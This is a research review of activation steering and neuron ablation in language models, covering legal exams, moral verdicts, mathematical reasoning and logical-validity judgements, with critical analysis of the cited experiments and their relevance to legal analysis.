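The random damage probably changed how Qwen3-8B wrote its answers, since it cannot have taught the model any Swiss law. Some of the original scores are below chance, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in the expected form, and a small disturbance could make this better or worse. Without a random control, an experimenter who had chosen those neurons on theoretical grounds could have reported that damaging them tripled the model's score on a law exam. Steering experiments that report gains on legal multiple-choice questions are open to the same doubt.

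GPT-OSS-20B's result on PIQA is stranger still, because silencing the supposedly essential neurons doubled its score.

### Do models have neurons for law?

If models had a general legal ability, the three legal tests should depend on some of the same neurons. Onami and colleagues found relatively high overlap among the neurons for these tests in five of the seven models. In three models, silencing the neurons for one legal test also tended weakly to lower scores on the other two. The researchers suggest that some components are used for legal questions across jurisdictions.

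The overlap may have other causes, such as the multiple-choice format. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, which were also tested with multiple-choice questions. Some neurons ranked in the top 0.5% for every test, including translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, these made up 2,055 of the 5,570 top-ranked neurons (37%), while GPT-OSS-20B had none.

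When Onami and colleagues removed the shared neurons from the lists and silenced the rest, accuracy fell only on the test used to find them. This is their best evidence that specialised neurons exist, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a common legal ability. If silencing the LEXam neurons doesn't harm performance on LexGLUE, those neurons are specialised for LEXam rather than for law. Comparing the legal tests with non-legal exams in the same language and format would help to settle this.

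The location of the neurons matters for editing because ROME rewrites a matrix in one of the middle MLPs, where Meng and colleagues had traced the recall of simple facts. In the two Gemma models, the important neurons clustered around the middle MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, many were in the parts of attention that determine which earlier words the model draws on. In the Qwen models, they were spread over all the layers. Onami and colleagues think their results may differ from the earlier work because their questions were longer than the single sentences used there. A legal problem requires the model to connect facts that are several sentences apart, so changing what one MLP returns for one subject may not affect much of the computation.

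Onami and colleagues hope that training aimed at the neurons they found will improve models in specialist fields, but they did not test this or amplify any neurons. Strengthening the neurons a model needs for a task does not necessarily improve its performance. For example, if a model needs certain neurons to read the question, raising their values won't necessarily help it analyse the case.

### From components to an explanation

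A list of important neurons does not explain how a model gets from the facts of a dispute to a conclusion. For a long time, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to provide that kind of explanation by breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted its focus toward research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading their activations more important for catching misbehaviour.

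Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still study what happens inside models, but they have become less willing to wait for a full explanation before using what they find.

Others are more optimistic about understanding individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steered open models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neither work concerns law, but if their claims carry over, researchers could inspect the thousands of neurons that Onami and colleagues listed and separate those that respond to legal content from those that handle exam format. They would still have to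 work out how the model weighs a nondisclosure agreement against the ease of reverse engineering.

### Changing a verdict

The published work in AI and law closest to a steering experiment on legal judgement concerns morality. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …". For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal values at the last token of one sentence from those of the other, and added a scaled copy of the difference at ten layers. They then measured how much this shifted the model's preference for words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong".

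Small shifts in preference happen by chance, so the researchers ran the same procedure on neutral sentences about things like the weather. A pair counted as a success only if the model's preference shifted in the expected direction, and by more than it had in 95% of the neutral results. At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) passed. The model preferred the permissive word for 253 pairs before steering and 278 after, a net change of 25 verdicts.

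Even the 20.1% success rate may be an overestimate. Liga and Yu chose the strength, 1.2, using the same pairs on which they report results, and they set the threshold using strengths no higher than 1.0. At a strength of 1.0, the success rate was only 3.5%.

Liga and Yu got a much more striking result by nudging a few neurons in two late layers. With five neurons per layer, all 284 pairs counted as flipped, and reversing the nudge reversed the effect. However, a shift had to be only half as large as before to count as a flip. Before each test, they also checked which way a neuron pushed the answer and set the direction of the nudge to match, so even neurons unrelated to morality would tend to push the right way. A comparison with random neurons would have been informative, and they list such placebo tests as a next step.

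Even if the same method worked perfectly on legal verdicts, it would not improve the analysis, because it would not help the model tell a good claim from a bad one. Suppose the model's preference for the plaintiff is 0.4 in the manufacturer's case and 0.9 in a weaker claim, where a positive number means the plaintiff wins. A vector that adds 1 to both gives 1.4 and 1.9, so the model still rates the weaker claim higher. Adding the same amount to every case leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same. The vector only moves the point at which the model starts finding for plaintiffs, which could raise accuracy if the model had generally found for plaintiffs too rarely.

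In practice, steering vectors don't affect every case equally, and Liga and Yu computed a separate one for each pair of sentences. But one sentence in each pair already had to point to the desired verdict. To write that sentence for a new dispute, a lawyer would first need to know how the case should be decided.

The informal constitutional experiment came closer to legal work because it steered Gemma 2 27B while the model wrote an opinion on a Supreme Court case. Steering toward a chosen principle made it appear in 11 of 25 opinions that had left it out, but made it less prominent in four others. Steering away from a principle removed it from five opinions and made it more prominent in seven. These results used a vector one-tenth the size of the model's own activations. A vector half the size of the activations turned the output into multilingual gibberish.

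The model's opinions in *Roe v. Wade* show why counting mentions of a principle is a poor measure of legal reasoning. Steering toward free expression produced an opinion that listed the principle last of five and described it as not directly relevant. The principle also appeared in the opinion produced by steering away from it.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have steered a model on a legal problem and had lawyers grade its analysis. Most experiments on whether steering improves reasoning have used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

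## Can steering bring out reasoning ability a model already has?

In mathematics, steering can bring out much of the reasoning ability that models otherwise gain through reinforcement learning. In the best results, adding one fixed vector at each layer makes a model about as accurate as retraining all of its weights. But researchers either trained those vectors on thousands of problems with checkable answers or used an existing reasoning model to decide when to steer. Nearly all the accuracy results come from mathematics and none from law, so any conclusion about legal analysis is an inference.

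### Gap recovered

Two tests appear in most of this work. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MATH-500 of 500 harder problems from mathematics competitions. A base model usually scores well below the reasoning model that developers make from it. Gap recovered is the share of that difference that an intervention closes:

gap recovered = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case. The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of MATH-500, and a reasoning model made from it by reinforcement learning solved 95.8%. Steering raised the base model's score to 81.8%, closing about 60% of the gap (20.7 of 34.7 points).

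A 60% recovery can still leave a large difference in reliability. The steered model failed on 18.2% of the problems, more than four times the trained model's 4.2%. The measure also depends heavily on the base score. If a poor prompt makes the base model look worse than it is, the gap widens, and closing the extra part is counted as an improvement from steering.

### Training one vector per layer

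The best case for steering comes from the trained vectors in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. Sinii and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and added a trainable vector, s, to the residual stream at the end of each layer:

h becomes h + s

Each layer has its own vector s, which is the same for every token and problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 of these vectors with 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.0016% of the model's size.

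Training starts with all the vectors at zero. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it has the correct final answer inside a marked box, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each solution with the model's other attempts:

advantage = reward − average reward on this problem

If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The optimiser adjusts the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

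On GSM8K, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.6% to 73.8%. LoRA reached 76.5% and full fine-tuning 78.9%, so the vectors recovered 94% of the gap. Sinii and colleagues also trained several models on a different collection of problems and averaged their scores over six tests, most of them harder than GSM8K:

| Model | Base (%) | Trained vectors (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
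| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors came within about a point of full fine-tuning in every model except the base version of Llama, where they closed roughly 70% of the gap. The vectors are the same for every problem, so they can't store solutions to particular problems, and the frozen weights must be doing nearly all of the mathematics.

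*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result with a small LoRA that imitated a model trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The LoRA had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model and learned from only 100 problems, but it matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs of models. In these experiments, a very small change to the model reproduced most of the benefit of RL, though researchers still dispute whether RL ever adds new abilities.

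### How much of the gain is the answer format?

A score of 0.6% on school word problems is suspiciously low, even for a small model. The scoring program looked for a boxed answer, so a base model that solved a problem but wrote the answer in an ordinary sentence would get no credit. The same base model scored 51.9% when Venhoff and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer prompt and had a language model grade the answers.

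With that baseline, the vectors' gain on GSM8K shrinks from 73 points to 22, and the share of the gap recovered falls from 94% to 81%. The two teams used different prompts and graders, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the model could achieve about 70% of the apparent gain without steering, given a more suitable prompt and a more lenient grader. The remaining 22 points are still a large improvement.

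Some gains also come from making the model less random. A model can sample its next token according to the probabilities it computes, or always pick the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues report both for the instruction-trained Llama. It averaged 11.7% with sampling, 21.5% with greedy decoding and 25.8% with sampling plus trained vectors. Greedy decoding alone thus provides 9.8 of the 14.1 points that separate the steered model from its starting point. (The base scores in the table above already use greedy decoding, so this doesn't inflate the gains there.)

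Researchers could make either mistake in a legal experiment. If a base model writes a sound analysis of the trade-secret dispute but never states the winner in the expected form, a vector that teaches only that form will appear to have improved the model's legal analysis.

### What the trained vectors do

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also tests each layer's effect separately by training a vector at only that layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at layer 14 brought the six-test average to 40.0%, close to the 42.9% from vectors at all 28 layers.

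A vector at the last layer was less effective but easier to understand, because no later layer processes it and it can only shift the probabilities of the next token. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Presumably an answer that begins "To solve this" tends to continue with a method, whereas other openings can lead straight to a guess.

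With greedy decoding, adding one word raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 24.8% to about 35%, more than half of the fully steered model's gain. The equivalent word for Llama was "Step", and the last-layer vector had a weaker effect in that model.

The vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a larger effect. It acted mainly through the final MLP and hardly changed which earlier words the model attended to. It made line breaks and code comments more likely. It also made "calculations" more likely where the model would have written "solution", which may have stopped the model from finishing too early. Vectors in the middle layers often worked better still, but the researchers did not determine exactly how. Those vectors might redirect attention between distant facts, which a legal problem would require.

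The steering effects the researchers could explain look more like good working habits than new mathematics. In legal analysis, similar steering might make a model begin with "The first issue is" instead of a verdict. That could help a base model a good deal, but would do little for a model that already works issue by issue.

The vectors sometimes also worked in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the instruction-trained version 94% as much as vectors trained on that version itself. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B worse. A vector trained for law on an open base model might need retraining for each version that lawyers use.

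### A hybrid of two models

The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained are always on. Venhoff and colleagues instead tried to separate the steps that make up reasoning from the decision about when to take each one. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Reinforcement learning had produced four of the reasoning models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 had produced another four, and QwQ-32B had been through both kinds of training. For each pair, they built a hybrid in three steps:

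1. They collected the reasoning model's solutions to about 12,000 questions in many subjects and averaged its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features then sorted the sentences into categories. Another language model gave the categories names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".
2. They trained one steering vector per category in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions, and wherever it would have written a different token, training adjusted the vector for that category to make the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector each time.
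3. The base model then wrote answers to new problems while the reasoning model read along. Where both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder read the reasoning model's activation and picked a category, and the hybrid added that category's vector to the base model.

In one MATH-500 problem, the hybrid had to find the largest possible value of a sum. It first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific numbers and found the correct answer, 17. The base model got the problem wrong without steering.

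The gap recovered depended strongly on how the reasoning model had been trained:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | 1,000 other MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
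| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both (QwQ-32B) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The average is 76% for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included, and the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. The hybrids steered about 5% to 12% of tokens in the pairs trained by reinforcement learning and 12% to 24% in the distilled pairs.

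Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already take, while distillation teaches it new ones. This fits how the methods work, since only distillation trains the model to copy a teacher, which may use steps the model hasn't learned.

On the two MATH tests, steering recovered between 49% and 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, below the 76% average. The smallest model had the highest recoveries on these tests, but it had little to recover, since reinforcement learning had raised its MATH-500 score by only nine points. Results for larger models on harder problems are a better guide to expert work, and there steering failed to recover about half of the improvement.

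The researchers ran four ablations, each removing or scrambling one part of the hybrid, to test which parts mattered. They used the 1.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. The complete hybrids for these models recovered about 77% of the gap on average over GSM8K and MATH-500.

- Picking a random category at each steered token cut the recovery to between 20% and 28%.
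- Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the models worse than the base model, at −28% and −13%.
- Randomising both the directions and the categories, so that only the learned strengths remained, gave −8% and −1%.
- Steering at random positions gave −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

The main result therefore depends on both the directions and the choice of category, and random disturbances can't explain it. They might explain some of the gains on legal multiple-choice questions that appeared when researchers silenced random neurons.

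### How much help does the hybrid get?

The hybrid runs the trained reasoning model at every token, so its success does not show that the base model could reason this well with only a few added vectors. Steering happens exactly where the reasoning model would have written something different, which is often where the base model is about to make a mistake. Suppose the base model is about to write that 9 × 7 is 56 and the reasoning model predicts 63. The disagreement signals a likely mistake, even though the category is only "calculation". This signal was still present when the researchers randomised the categories, and it may account for some of the 20% to 28% that remained.

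Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied occasionally, carry too little information to determine correct answers. A rough calculation makes this less certain. A choice among 15 categories carries up to about four bits, so 60 steered tokens could carry more than 200 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only ten. A better argument is that vectors shared across thousands of problems have no obvious way to encode the digits of a particular answer. Replacing the trigger with one that reads only the base model's activations would show how much the base model can do alone, but none of the ablations does this.

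The prompts also favour steering. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step, but left this instruction out for the base models and the hybrids so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors. Under this plain prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B on all three tests, so the prompt probably kept the larger model from showing some of its ability. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap without steering.

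The low recovery for distilled models is also ambiguous. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that distillation may have taught these models steps that the base models lack, or that the optimiser may have failed to find vectors for steps the base models can take. The fairest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, because reinforcement learning and distillation raised it to similar scores on MATH-500, 95.8% and 97.5%. Steering recovered 60% of the gap between the base model and the reinforcement-learning version, but only 15% of the gap for the distilled version. Model size and the width of the gap can't explain this difference, although the quality of the vectors still could.

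### A direction that works in only one of two models

A smaller experiment helps explain why distilled models may be harder to reproduce. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

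They ran both models over the same reasoning texts and recorded activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they then subtracted the average activation over the full texts to get one steering vector. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often. Adding either vector to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore contained a direction related to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that distillation connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

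Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of Llama models, the same pair in which Venhoff and colleagues recovered essentially nothing. They found the direction in many passages where no backtracking followed, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. They also measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", which doesn't show whether the second attempt was better.

The same may be true of the trade-secret factors that Zhang and Ashley read from base models. If a base model represents a factor but hasn't learned to give it weight in an argument, amplifying the factor's direction would change little.

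### Training vectors without an answer key

Few legal questions have an answer that a program can check, so a method that needs no answer key would be especially useful for law. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) replaces the answer key with a vote. The model attempts each problem dozens of times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that agree with it. As in the earlier work, training changes only one added vector per layer.

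Steering vectors trained without the true answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.7%. Training the vectors on the true answers instead gave 75.5%. Training used the test problems themselves, but the vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3% to 70.9%. These gains are good evidence of elicitation, because the training signal came entirely from the model's own attempts. A vote among the untrained model's answers already scored 73.4%.

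The results also complicate the claim that vectors match full fine-tuning. When Vakada and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the true answers, it reached 87.9%, more than 12 points above vectors trained on the same answers. Some of that gap may come from memorisation, because the answers belonged to the test problems and the researchers report the check on other problems only for the vectors. But the vectors may also have been unable to use information that full fine-tuning could use.

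A vote is only helpful when the right answer is already the most popular. If the right answer leads its strongest rival by a margin Δ, there are K possible answers and the model makes G attempts, then:

chance that the vote is wrong ≤ (K − 1) × exp(−GΔ² / 2)

Suppose a case has two possible outcomes and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Then Δ is 0.2, and the formula limits the chance of a wrong vote to 28% with 64 attempts and 0.6% with 256. If the model picks the right outcome only 40% of the time, more attempts make a wrong vote more likely, and training reinforces the mistake. Something like this may have happened in a test of math problems with pictures, where the trained model gave the answer 0 to all 49 questions about differences in age.

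A model often makes the same legal error in different attempts. If it takes the manufacturer's word that its process was secret, it would probably do so in most of its attempts, and a majority vote would preserve the error.

### Controlling how much a model checks its work

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) describes another method, which steers a model's tendency to doubt its own reasoning, a habit that matters to lawyers. It uses a pair of models that translate activations into written explanations and back. In one solution to a competition problem, Vitenko found 35 places where the model was about to express doubt. At each place, he edited the explanation's prediction of what would come next to say that the model would carry on. He translated the original and edited explanations back into activations and averaged the differences into a single steering vector, which he added at paragraph breaks while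 Qwen3-1.7B worked on other problems.

On GSM8K, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, by 3 points on MATH-500 as a whole, 8 on its hardest level and 7 on a set of recent competition problems. The vector also shortened the reasoning of three larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, but each lost between 3 and 6 points on the competition problems.

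Steering may have caused those losses by suppressing checks that the model needed, though Vitenko's tests don't rule out other causes. Even in the solution that supplied the vector, one doubt was useful, because the model had noticed that its calculated area of 624 contradicted the 288 given in the problem. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to begin (AUC 0.84), but neither of the two selective methods Vitenko tried improved the balance between length and accuracy.

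The method was built to shorten reasoning, so its results leave open whether adding doubt would improve accuracy. They do show that a vector can control how often a model checks its work without controlling whether it chooses the right checks. The hybrid needed a trained reasoning model to make that kind of choice. A simple prompt was also hard to beat. Asking the model to solve GSM8K problems concisely saved 34.9% of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

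### What would have to hold in law

These results would carry over to legal analysis only if the model already produced good analyses some of the time, which lawyers could check by reading a sample of its answers. A large open model is more promising than Llama 3.1 8B, which did very badly on the Swiss law exams. GSM8K problems require little more than arithmetic and common sense, but the outcome of a trade-secret case may depend on a precedent that a small model has never learned.

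The model's main weakness would also have to be one that a habit can correct. Accepting the client's story is a good candidate, since a steering vector might make the model look for the supplier's best argument before it reaches a conclusion. But timing would matter, as it did in mathematics. In that dispute, it is useful to question whether the access controls were adequate, but the model would waste effort questioning whether the parties signed an agreement if nobody contests it.

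Training the vectors would then require a score that separates good analysis from bad. In mathematics, a correct final number is usually a good sign that the reasoning was sound, but a correct legal verdict is a much weaker sign. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's sound analyses name the right winner 80% of the time and its careless ones 60%, and that it writes equal numbers of each. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.7, so sound analyses have an average advantage of only 0.1 and careless ones −0.1. If sound analyses always named the right winner and careless ones never did, the advantages would be 0.5 and −0.5. Training on verdicts would still favour good analysis, but only weakly, and it would reward many careless answers.

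Building a hybrid would avoid the need for a new score, but it would require a reasoning model that is already good at law, and anyone who had such a model could use it directly. The hybrid would still be useful as an experiment, because it could show whether legal training had taught the model new reasoning steps or only when to use steps it already knew.

The categories would also need to come from legal reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues' questions covered many subjects, but they acknowledge that their categories lean towards mathematics. The smallest reasoning model had a category called "Legal Findings and Conclusions", supposedly for sentences that apply legal rules to facts and state the result. But the example given for it only describes a buyer suing a seller and the seller asking an attorney whether the contract required arbitration, so the feature may respond to legal subject matter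 rather than to a step in legal reasoning. A useful set of categories would have to distinguish citing *Mason* from explaining why *Mason* doesn't apply, for example.

Formal logic tests part of this problem more closely than mathematics does, because a program can check whether an argument is valid even when its subject matter makes a wrong conclusion tempting.

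## Can steering improve judgements of logical validity?

Steering can make small models much better at judging whether a simple argument is valid, and for one model it worked better than fine-tuning. But the most successful methods rely on labelled examples of valid and invalid arguments, or on a separate logic program that works out the answer. The evidence comes from logic puzzles and other general tests, so any conclusions about law are inferences.

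### The content effect

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Language models, like people, are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. This bias is called the content effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because things that aren't flowers, such as cats, also need water.

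A sympathetic outcome could likewise make a model miss a gap in a legal argument. Suppose an inventor explains a process to a large company at a trade fair, without asking for confidentiality, and the company copies it and ruins the inventor. A ruling for the inventor seems fair, so a model might accept a trade-secret claim without noticing that the inventor never kept the process secret, which the claim requires.

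Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect on syllogisms about everyday categories such as dogs and labradors. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, judged these shares correctly:

| | Believable conclusion (%) | Unbelievable conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid argument | 67.5 | 98.0 |

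The content effect is the average advantage the model gets when belief and logic agree:

content effect = ½ [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

The researchers also computed one direction for "valid" and another for "plausible" from the model's activations. The two were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.64, whereas the validity direction was nearly unrelated to two control concepts. Adding the plausibility vector could flip a model's judgement of validity. Across ten models, content effects tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

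Steering is worth using here only if it reduces bias more than chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. Without any steering, this prompting removed most of the bias, cutting the content effect from 34.8 to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 in Qwen3-14B.

### Choosing which way to steer

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested steering on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that apples are fruits. They computed each model's steering vector by contrasting the training arguments the model judged correctly with those it got wrong. They then added the vector in the third quarter of the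 layers, where probes could best detect validity.

Static steering applies the same vector at the same strength to every argument. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6% and cut its content effect (measured slightly differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues') from 44.0 to 6.4 points. Better models gained less. Qwen2.5-7B improved by one point, Gemma 2 9B became less biased but lost 1.7 points of accuracy, and no steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

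A negative strength generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive one improved it on invalid arguments. So the vector mostly changed how readily a model answered "valid", much as Liga and Yu's vectors shifted moral verdicts. This explains the failures, because one fixed strength can correct a model that says "valid" too often but can't correct mistakes in both directions.

The researchers therefore developed K-CAST, a version of conditional steering that chooses the direction separately for each argument:

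1. It stores the model's activation for each training argument, labelled valid or invalid.
2. For a new argument, it finds the stored activations most similar to the new one.
3. It takes a majority vote of their labels.
4. It steers the model towards "valid" or "invalid" according to the vote.

K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. A simpler version, which compared each new activation with one summary vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, reached 81.0%. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed at 85.3% with K-CAST, though its content effect fell slightly.

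By the third step, K-CAST has already classified the argument as valid or invalid by a vote, and the steering makes the model agree with that result. The gain is still partly elicitation, because the vote is based on the model's own activations, which must contain information about validity that the model failed to use. But a developer could skip the steering and report the result of the vote directly. Using the same method in law would require many arguments that lawyers had already labelled sound or unsound.

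Valentino and colleagues checked static steering for side effects in three models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 2% to 4% in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B and by 9% to 12% in Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, a true-or-false test of longer deductions, Llama gained 4.0 points and Qwen gained 2.8, but Gemma lost 10. All three scored between 52% and 57% after steering, little better than guessing. Gemma's score also fell from 92.0% to 85.6% on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model notices when formal logic leads to a conclusion that conflicts with the facts.

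### Arguments in other languages

In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) show how much this kind of steering depends on the classifier. They built their steering from English syllogisms and tested it in nine other languages, including German, Chinese and Telugu. A probe trained on English first classified each argument as valid or invalid. The simplest method then moved the activation towards the average for correctly judged arguments in the predicted class.

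| Model | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Steered accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the probe alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.4 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 77.0 | 82.7 |

These are averages over the nine languages. Steering helped every model, but in each case the probe was more accurate than the model it steered. When the probe guessed correctly, the steered model was right at least 97% of the time. (The figures don't fit together exactly. Llama supposedly answered correctly whenever the probe did, so its accuracy should not be lower than the probe's.)

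Steering also helped when the arguments were reworded. With steering, Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.3% on the English arguments and 88.7% on paraphrases of them. Its unsteered score fell by a similar amount, so steering raised the score about as much on the paraphrases as on the originals. Maraia and colleagues say their methods amplify a reasoning ability that the model already has, but can't create one.

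Transfer between languages is encouraging for a lawyer who works in several of them, but it is different from transfer between legal systems. Translating a syllogism from English into Telugu does not change whether it is valid, but a claim that succeeds in Alabama may fail in Zurich because the legal rule is different.

### Steering towards arguments without content

*Abstract Activation Spaces* describes a method that tries to remove the distracting content. The researchers paired 2,780 English syllogisms with abstract versions, so that "all flowers need water" became "all X need Y". The abstract version doesn't mention flowers, so the model's associations with flowers can't affect its judgement of the argument.

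For each of five or six neighbouring layers, they trained a small network called an Abstractor. It takes the model's activation for an ordinary syllogism and predicts the activation for an abstract one with the same validity. The model reads each new argument twice. The first reading supplies the Abstractors with their input, and during the second, the method blends their prediction, â, into the model's own activations:

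h becomes (1 − α)h + αâ

The strength α rises from zero at the start of the argument to its maximum at the end. Unlike a fixed steering vector, â is different for each argument.

Maraia and colleagues compared steering with chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief and logic agree and those where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap would score 56.

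| Model | No intervention | Chain-of-thought | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 94.8 |

Steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, outperformed fine-tuning on Mistral. The researchers suggest that reasoning circuits in some models are easier to reach through activations than through weights, but steering also used more training, which may explain the result. Mistral's fine-tuning, a variant of LoRA, made five passes through the data, while the Abstractors could make up to 150. Based on the published settings, Mistral's Abstractors also have about 47 million trainable parameters, compared with roughly 14 million for its fine-tuning.

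The table probably understates how well chain-of-thought prompting works, because the prompt told models to be concise and finish within a few sentences. Qwen3-14B scored 83.1 with this prompt and 97.8 with steering. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let the same model reason step by step, it judged 96.7% of their syllogisms correctly, or about 95 on the table's scale. The two teams used different syllogisms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that steering has only a small advantage over chain-of-thought prompting in that model.

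Short reasoning can repeat the bias. One model was given the argument that all cows are mammals and some mammals are not birds, therefore no birds are cows. It called the argument valid and explained that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but isn't one of the premises.

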